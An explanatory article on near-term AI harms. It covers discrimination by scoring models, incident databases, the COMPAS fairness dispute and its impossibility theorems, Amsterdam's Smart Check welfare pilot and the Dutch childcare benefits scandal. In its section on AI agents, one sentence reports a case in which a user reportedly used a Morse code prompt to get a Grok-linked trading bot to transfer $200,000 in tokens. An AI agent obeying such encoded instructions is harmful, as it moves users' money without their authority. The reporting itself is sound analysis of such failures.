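# Near-term AI harms: discrimination, social imbalance and financial risk from systems already in use

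## What counts as a near-term AI harm?

Near-term AI harms are the losses, injuries and unfair decisions that come from deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning those used by a company, a government or the public rather than those in laboratory tests. For example, a bank's software turns down a loan application, a welfare office's software picks out a claimant for investigation, or a criminal clones a daughter's voice and phones her mother for ransom. Researchers distinguish these harms from the dangers they expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The label "near-term" is a little misleading, because many of the harms are years old.

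Near-term harms can come from both powerful and simple systems. Some deployed systems are among the most powerful programs ever built, while others only add up a dozen weighted facts about a person, which can still deprive someone of a flat. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by how many people they reach and whether recovery is possible. They class biased hiring and lending software among individual and local risks. Risks become catastrophic when they reach around a tenth of the world's population, and existential risks are those of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie note that people disagree about how much attention each end of the scale deserves.

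### Systems that score, judge and act

A scoring model turns a fixed set of facts about a person into a number, such as a credit score. A credit-scoring model weighs debts, missed payments and similar facts according to what happened with past borrowers, and estimates how likely this borrower is to default. Someone then chooses a cut-off score.

The damage such a cut-off does depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are cheating (a base rate of 2%), with software whose false positive rate is 5%. Even if the software catches all 200, it also flags 490 honest people, so most of those flagged have done nothing wrong, despite the small error rate.

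A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on vast amounts of text that can read, write and judge documents on instruction. A recruiter might paste in three hundred applications and ask for the best twenty. Nobody has specified in advance which facts are relevant. The model processes the full text of each application, including the applicant's name, school, career gaps and phrasing, so it is harder to find out which of these affected the ranking.

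An AI agent takes actions, such as buying a plane ticket or sending a payment, as well as giving answers. Its mistakes may therefore take effect before anybody checks its work. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a survey of new entries in a public archive of AI harms, lists a May 2026 case in which a user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

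Many employers and lenders will combine several kinds of AI system. An LLM can read the application, a scoring model can rank it, and an agent can send the rejection.

### Discrimination, imbalance and loss

Discrimination in the legal sense concerns protected groups, which the law defines by traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Suppose a warehouse is hiring packers. If the manager rejects an application because a woman sent it, he commits disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of her membership in a protected group. Suppose instead that he considers all applications equally but hires nobody shorter than 175 centimetres. The rule does not mention sex, but it excludes most women and far fewer men. Whether this is disparate impact depends on the reason for the rule. If packers have to reach a high shelf and no ladder fits in the aisle, the rule may be lawful.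 If a step stool would do, the rule has a disparate impact because it disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if the manager meant well. European lawyers make nearly the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

Software can easily produce disparate impact by accident because it relies heavily on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for others. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A hospital may use past bills to identify its sickest patients, but people who struggle to see a doctor run up small bills however ill they are. Deleting the "race" column does little when other columns carry the same information.

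Human reviewers are supposed to catch such errors but often do not. One reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it. A caseworker with eighty files may accept a red flag because only overruling it requires a justification.

The errors can also coincide across organisations. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same or similar models, so a person misjudged by one organisation is likely to be misjudged in the same way by the next. Suppose ten employers each have a one-in-five chance of rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use a single model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in five.

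Social imbalance is a shift in income, opportunity, access or influence that favours some people, firms or countries over others. It can happen without anyone breaking the law. For example, when a company lawfully replaces half its call-centre staff with software, money moves from wages to the company's owners and the software's seller. Whether a particular shift is a harm is open to argument, since the callers in this example may get a cheaper and quicker service. Concern is usually about the size of the shift and who ends up with the power. Grey and Segerie list the concentration of power and mass unemployment among the ways AI could damage whole societies without any single system going wrong.

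Financial risk falls on households and on the financial system. A household loses money when pricing software overcharges it, when a scammer uses a cloned voice, or when an agent pays the wrong bill. The danger to the system is what regulators call systemic risk: trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the whole economy. Monoculture matters here too, because trading firms whose models all give the signal to sell at the same moment can push down the very prices to which those models react. (Grey and Segerie use "systemic" much more broadly, for any harm that emerges from the way AI fits into society.)

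These classes of harm overlap considerably. When a bank refuses someone a mortgage because of their postcode, the refusal is both discrimination and a financial loss, and such refusals on a large scale amount to a social imbalance.

### Grades of evidence

The strength of evidence for these harms varies widely. A documented harm has happened to real people, an experimental finding is an effect researchers measured in a test, and a projected risk is a harm someone argues is possible. For example, the claim that hiring software puts older applicants at a disadvantage would describe a documented harm if the software had rejected real applicants because of their age, an experimental finding if researchers had measured that effect using made-up applications, and a projected risk if someone had only argued that it could happen.

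A harm counts as documented when evidence shows that a system harmed specific people in specific events. For example, a woman of 56 applies to a named employer, the employer's software rejects her, and the employer's records, an admission or a court's finding shows that she was rejected because of her age or a proxy for it. Few cases have evidence this complete. An allegation, such as the one that opened Mobley v. Workday, an American lawsuit over screening software, does not count as a documented harm until evidence supports it.

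An experimenter might instead write a thousand résumés, make a copy of each that differs only in the graduation year, and run both sets through the software. If the software passes 30% of the "younger" résumés and 24% of the "older" ones, the callback gap is six percentage points. The callback gap is the difference between the rates at which two otherwise identical groups of applicants are invited to the next stage. This result is good evidence of how the software treats those résumés under the settings tested, but it does not establish that any employer used the software that way or that anyone missed out on a job.

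Stated as a projected risk, the claim might be that if most large employers come to use the same screening model, an applicant it marks down for her age could be shut out of an entire occupation. This argument rests on assumptions about how widely employers will adopt the model and how closely its errors will coincide across employers, and each is open to challenge. Nobody has yet observed the outcome.

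The grades rank the strength of the evidence, not the seriousness of the harm. A documented harm may be a week's delay in a refund, and a projected risk may be a banking crisis. Even top-grade evidence has limits. One well-documented rejection proves that such things happen but is almost no help in estimating how often. The experiment does provide a frequency, though under artificial conditions.

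### Incident databases and the missing rate

People who want to know how often AI causes harm usually turn to incident databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes as "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports on AI mishaps". It is modeled on aviation's shared archive of accidents and incidents, which has done much to make air travel safer, according to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. In aviation, accidents involve substantial damage or loss of life, and incidents are events in which the risk of an accident rises sharply.

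The rules for AI are looser. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors decide whether the system is implicated by asking if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. In a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage. It counts if a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors classify a study that exposes a weakness as an "issue" rather than an incident, and they normally leave forecasts out. These distinctions are close to the three grades of evidence.

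The word "alleged" matters in that definition because the editors do not adjudicate the claims they collect. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists Incident 37, an early record with 34 separate reports about an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. Amazon reportedly trained the tool on ten years of résumés that came largely from men, and the record's title states that it "allegedly displayed gender bias".

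The AI Incident Database's numbering had passed 1,800 by late November 2026, when its *Large language model developers* page included an Incident 1836. The database has somewhat fewer live records, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The non-profit Globaia, citing Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the figures for past years keep changing. For example, Atherton lists a wrongful arrest from June 2021 among the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026.

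Another count is more than ten times as large. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to gather and classify news stories. In early December 2026 it showed about 19,660 "incidents and hazards". A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies the label broadly. It counts a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and Tesla's plans for driverless cars as hazards, and it lists a single fall in the price of Bitcoin twice. An incident requires actual harm, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, yet the software gave that label to a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money. The two counts follow such different rules that they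 hardly measure the same thing. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the field had no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

Even with better definitions, neither total would give a rate of harm, which is the number of harmful decisions divided by the number of all decisions. The second number is missing because companies and agencies rarely publish how many people their software has scored, ranked or refused. A rise from 100 incidents a year to 362 could therefore mean more dangerous systems, the same systems in far wider use, or more journalists covering incidents.

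The top number is also incomplete, and the gaps are uneven. Reporting is voluntary, so some sampling bias is inevitable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges this about its own severity ratings, which draw on the database. The cases also depend on which leads editors follow. The summer 2026 batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed fabricated election videos there and went back through the local press. Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to over-represent rich countries, famous companies and news in English, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations or during routine administration.

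Hiring, lending and welfare decisions are mostly of that hidden sort. Someone who sends $14,000 to a fake celebrity soon finds out that something went wrong, but a job applicant rejected by form letter may never learn that software was involved, let alone that it treated other people better. As one would expect, Atherton's 148 new incidents in the archive include 27 on scams and impersonation and only five on employment, pricing and profiling. One of those five is an allegation that tools from the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. These counts don't show that biased hiring software is rare. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is no evidence that a sector has no incidents.

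The amount of harm also varies widely from one incident to another. One record covers a woman in Ontario who lost her savings to a deepfake, and another covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake. If a screening tool handled ten million applications and wrongly rejected one in a hundred, it would harm 100,000 people, but the database might hold one entry on it or none. Social imbalance is the hardest harm to record, because the loss of jobs across an industry has no specific date or single victim to enter in the form.

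The databases can establish that a kind of harm occurs and show how each case came about. Measuring how often it occurs requires either logs, which courts and regulators can sometimes force the deployer to disclose, or tests in which researchers submit matched applications to the software and count the responses.

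## Why do automated decisions discriminate, and can they be made fair?

Most automated decisions about people rest on a forecast. Developers collect past cases, choose a quantity to predict (the target), and use software to find which facts predict it best. A bank, hospital or welfare office then acts on the resulting score. These decisions can disadvantage one group even if nobody involved is prejudiced. The disadvantage can come from the choice of target, from facts that act as proxies for group membership, from the past cases, or from the new cases that the system's own decisions create.

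### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

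The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later medical records, a level of access outsiders rarely get. The software did not use race. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

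Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients, and worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. This happened because the software predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated the forecast as a measure of medical need. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

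Cost was a poor proxy for need because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. One likely reason, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, is that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when they are insured. Distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients are also likely reasons. In one trial that randomly assigned doctors, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

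To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

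The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in the target they predicted. The table shows which patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
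| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets were defensible choices and performed similarly, but the last selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

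The skewed ranking is a documented harm because the hospital used these scores to offer help to real patients. The 46.5% and 84% figures come from simulations and stored data, so they indicate what a better system could do, not what patients have since received.

Developers can look for this kind of mistake before they build anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity that compares candidate targets using a small sample. On health-care data with the same choice of targets, 1,024 patients, or 3% of the total, were enough to identify the fairer target. The problem is common because the outcome people care about is often hard to measure. An employer wants to predict good work but has only supervisors' ratings, and a police force wants to predict crime but has only records of the crimes it noticed.

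### Proxies, skewed data and feedback loops

Leaving out race did not protect the Black patients in that hospital, and it is rarely enough elsewhere. Training gives weight to any fact that improves the forecast. If one group has worse recorded outcomes, those facts include ones correlated with membership in the group, whether or not anybody intended it.

Several weak clues can together strongly indicate which group a person belongs to. Suppose two groups are the same size, and three otherwise unrelated facts are each three times as common in the first group as in the second. A person to whom all three apply is 27 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, so the probability that they belong to the first is 96%. A developer who checked each fact separately might think all of them harmless.

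Deleting every proxy is seldom practical, because many proxies also carry legitimate information. For example, a defendant's record of previous offences helps to predict reoffending, but it also depends on how heavily the police watched certain people and on who accepted a plea bargain (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long road to fairer algorithms*). A developer who removed all data affected by past bias might have none left.

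The past cases may come mostly from one group. Suppose 95% of a model's training cases belong to group A, and the model is right about 90% of group A but only 60% of group B. Its overall accuracy is still 88.5%, so a manager who sees only that figure would miss the problem. Kusner and Loftus suspect this imbalance is the cause when face-detection software struggles with Black faces. Collecting more cases will help with that problem, but not when the recorded outcomes are unfair judgements. If supervisors have underrated women for years, training the model on more of their ratings will make it reproduce that bias more precisely.

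Once a system is in use, its decisions create the data for the next version. Suppose one in ten welfare claimants' files contains a mistake in both the north and south of a city. Last year, inspectors happened to check 600 northern files and 400 southern ones, so they found 60 mistakes in the north and 40 in the south. If software now divides 1,000 new checks in proportion to the mistakes found, the inspectors repeat the same split and get the same results. Each year's results seem to confirm that the north needs more checks. If the software instead concentrates checks wherever the most mistakes are on record, the north soon gets all of them. Counting mistakes per check would show that the two districts have the same mistake rate, but only while inspectors keep checking some files in both.

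This loop is one-sided in lending. A bank's records show which borrowers defaulted, but the bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### The COMPAS dispute

Even people who agree on the data may disagree about whether a system is fair. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method and the counts. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

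| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black reoffenders to be labeled low risk.

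Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and defendants with such scores reoffended at about the same rate for both races, 63% and 59%. If the same score had meant a different likelihood of reoffending for each race, judges would have had a reason to treat two people with that score differently.

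ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend and checked how COMPAS had rated them, while Northpointe grouped them by rating and checked how many reoffended. A Black defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about ProPublica's measure, as does a judge deciding whom to release about Northpointe's.

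Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. ProPublica also ran a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later conduct. However, the regression left out the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also uses. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important problem in the data files on two-year reoffending, so the base rates in particular deserve caution. The base rates also measure arrests, and police do not catch everyone equally often. The two tests would conflict even without these problems, because the conflict follows from algebra.

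### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out that algebra. It uses four quantities, each of them measured within a single group:

- p is the base rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

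Suppose the group has N people. Then p × N of them have the outcome, and the system catches a share (1 − FNR) of those:

correct flags = p × N × (1 − FNR)

The PPV fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one. If 70% of flags are correct, for example, there are 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones. In general:

wrong flags = p × N × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people without the outcome, which is (1 − p) × N. The N cancels out, leaving:

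FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. This term rises with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome and the system correctly flags 350 of them. Since 70% of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in all, 150 of them wrongly. The group has 500 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 200 people have the outcome, and the system correctly flags 140 of them and flags 200 people in all. The 60 wrong flags fall on 800 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 7.5%. A person without the outcome is four times as likely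 to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

One way to equalize the false positive rates is to flag more innocent people in the second group, 240 instead of 60. That raises the group's rate to 30%, but only 37% of its flags are then correct, so a flag no longer means the same thing for both groups. Another way is to flag far fewer people in the first group. If the PPV stays at 0.7, lowering that group's false positive rate to 7.5% means the system catches only about 88 of the 500 people with the outcome.

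The formula also accounts for the COMPAS figures. In Broward County, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and FNRs, that difference would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova found significant imbalances at a stricter cut-off for "higher risk" as well as at ProPublica's, which critics had called too low.

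Her impossibility result applies to yes-or-no classifications. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only useful exception is a PPV of 1, where the system never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

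- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the outcome, in each group separately.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of its members with it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, an easy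 but useless solution is to give everyone the same score.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges would face the same limit as software.

Since the tests conflict, the choice between them should depend on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose a court jails every higher-risk defendant for 30 days and releases everyone else. On ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and their white counterparts 7 days, so the false positive rate matters a great deal. In the hospital programme, flagged patients got help, so the people who lost out were the sick patients the software missed.

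Passing one of these tests does not make a system fair either, because they all rely on the recorded outcome being correct. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that if police are quicker to decide that minorities have broken parole, a model can satisfy calibration or equal error rates and still preserve the officers' bias.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

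Officials in Amsterdam knew about these problems when they designed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Work began in 2019, the year the national childcare benefits scandal came to light, and the city wanted to show that it could do better. It consulted outside experts, tested for bias and sought advice from a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. Few systems of this kind have had such close outside scrutiny. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and worked on the story with the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports describes the method in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

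People under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit from an official. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people than its caseworkers did and be right more often.

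The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scoring people can follow. But they trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from caseworkers' judgements. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

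The city then had to define fairness. It decided that wrongly flagged people should make up the same share of every group, so that no group would bear more of the burden of needless investigations. This share is measured against the whole group, whereas the false positive rate is measured against only those members who gave no cause for investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
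| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who gave no cause (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On three of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so one could also call the model biased against the Dutch. The percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others had given cause for investigation. With such different base rates, some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

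The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also wrongly flagged more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

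To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities that had deserved investigation and to applications from other people that had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and the label "investigation worthy" in the training data, so proxies for nationality became less useful for prediction.

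On the old applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps widened. The share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too.

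In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. An employee checked every flag before an investigation began, and staff were trained about automation bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the pilot. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now worse off than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

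The summary of the final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, is more favorable. According to it, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there are no human results from the same months to compare. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. Part of the reversal could be chance, since the 1,600 applications were split into smaller groups by sex and nationality.

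Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager wanted another year of testing, although he accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

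The impossibility theorems explain why a correction on one measure could widen a gap on another, but not why the model failed on the measure the city had chosen or why it performed poorly. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low, since the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life does, and a higher threshold could have fixed the poor performance. Equal treatment in the test data did not carry over to new applicants, and the reversal of the bias remains unexplained.

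### Improvement without perfection

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this uncomfortable. In the Pulitzer Center's account, Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. On this view, a model should be compared with the process it would replace, and it could still be fairer than that process even though the theorems rule out perfect fairness.

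The mathematics supports that reply. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, but the theorems prove less than that. In the example of two groups of 1,000, a better model might have a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups. The false positive rates would then fall from 30% and 7.5% to 10% and 2.5%. Innocent members of the first group would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second, but the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5. Flags would also be more reliable in both groups, and the model would miss fewer people.

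Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that a government may legitimately use data about the past to judge what its citizens will do. That objection concerns whether to build such a system at all, so neither greater accuracy nor a bias test can settle it. He also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such unfairness is hard to test for in practice, because combining characteristics quickly multiplies the number of subgroups and leaves fewer people in each.

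For uses that people do accept, a promising technique is to search for a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate. Such models often exist because of what researchers call model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that models with the same overall accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same person, and that very different kinds of model can be about equally accurate. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past applicants, and each gets 900 of them right. Both wrongly refuse 50 creditworthy people, but the first model wrongly refuses 40 women and 10 men, while the second wrongly refuses 25 of each. The lender can choose the second model without losing any accuracy.

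To find a less discriminatory model, a developer trains many models, varying the input facts, the sample of past cases or the type of model. The developer discards those that are clearly less accurate and compares the rest for disparate impact. American discrimination law already lets a plaintiff answer a firm's business justification by pointing to a policy that would serve the firm equally well with less disparate impact, and the model with the least disparate impact could be such a policy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes growing interest among lawyers and computer scientists in using multiplicity, the existence of many similarly accurate models, to find these alternatives.

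Firms can fairly object that such a search has no natural end, because the next model might always be less discriminatory than the best so far. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as long as it can expect a large enough further reduction in disparate impact to justify training more. If the first 20 models cut the gap in approval rates from 12 points to 7, and the next 50 cut it only to 6.8, the firm has a good case for stopping. The aim is to let a firm show with statistics that it has searched enough.

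Even the fairest model found by such a search may do badly if every candidate predicts the wrong thing. In the hospital case, the largest improvement came from replacing cost as the target, which a search limited to accurate predictors of cost would not have found. Developers also compare models on data they already have, and Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair on such data. The best of a hundred models on one set of past cases may have scored well partly by chance, so developers need to test it on cases not used in the search, and to keep checking it once its decisions affect real people.

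## What went wrong when governments automated welfare and policing?

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot, so its mistakes affected few people. The Dutch tax authority, Australia's welfare department and some American police forces acted on their systems' results for years. All three did documented harm, but software was only one of the causes, and its contribution varied from case to case.

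### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013 the tax authority, which checked their claims, launched a system to catch fraud early, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The system used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model, which scored how likely each application was to be inaccurate. A high score could lead a civil servant to carry out extra checks, though it was not proof that anything was wrong. The model also adjusted itself based on past results, which left it open to the feedback loops already described.

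Unlike the American hospital software, which left out race, the Dutch model used nationality directly. *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (Dutch News, 2021) reports that Amnesty's researchers found "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among the inputs and concluded that it gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. Politico instead lists dual nationality and low income as big risk indicators. The two accounts don't quite match, since many people with two nationalities are Dutch citizens.

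The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers all of the authority's enforcement, so it does not isolate the model's effect.

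What officials did next was far more damaging than an extra check. The government now uses five criteria to decide whether they treated a parent with bias, which the state secretary responsible set out in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026):

- They stopped the allowance without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
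- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- They refused or cut the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

If a family received €10,000 a year for five years and could not prove that it made one payment of €300, a proportionate rule might require it to return €300. If officials instead set the allowance to nil for all five years, the family would owe €50,000. Chermaine Leysner, a mother affected by the scandal, got a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance for every year since 2008. Politico reports that such demands pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, many of them on low incomes or from ethnic minorities.

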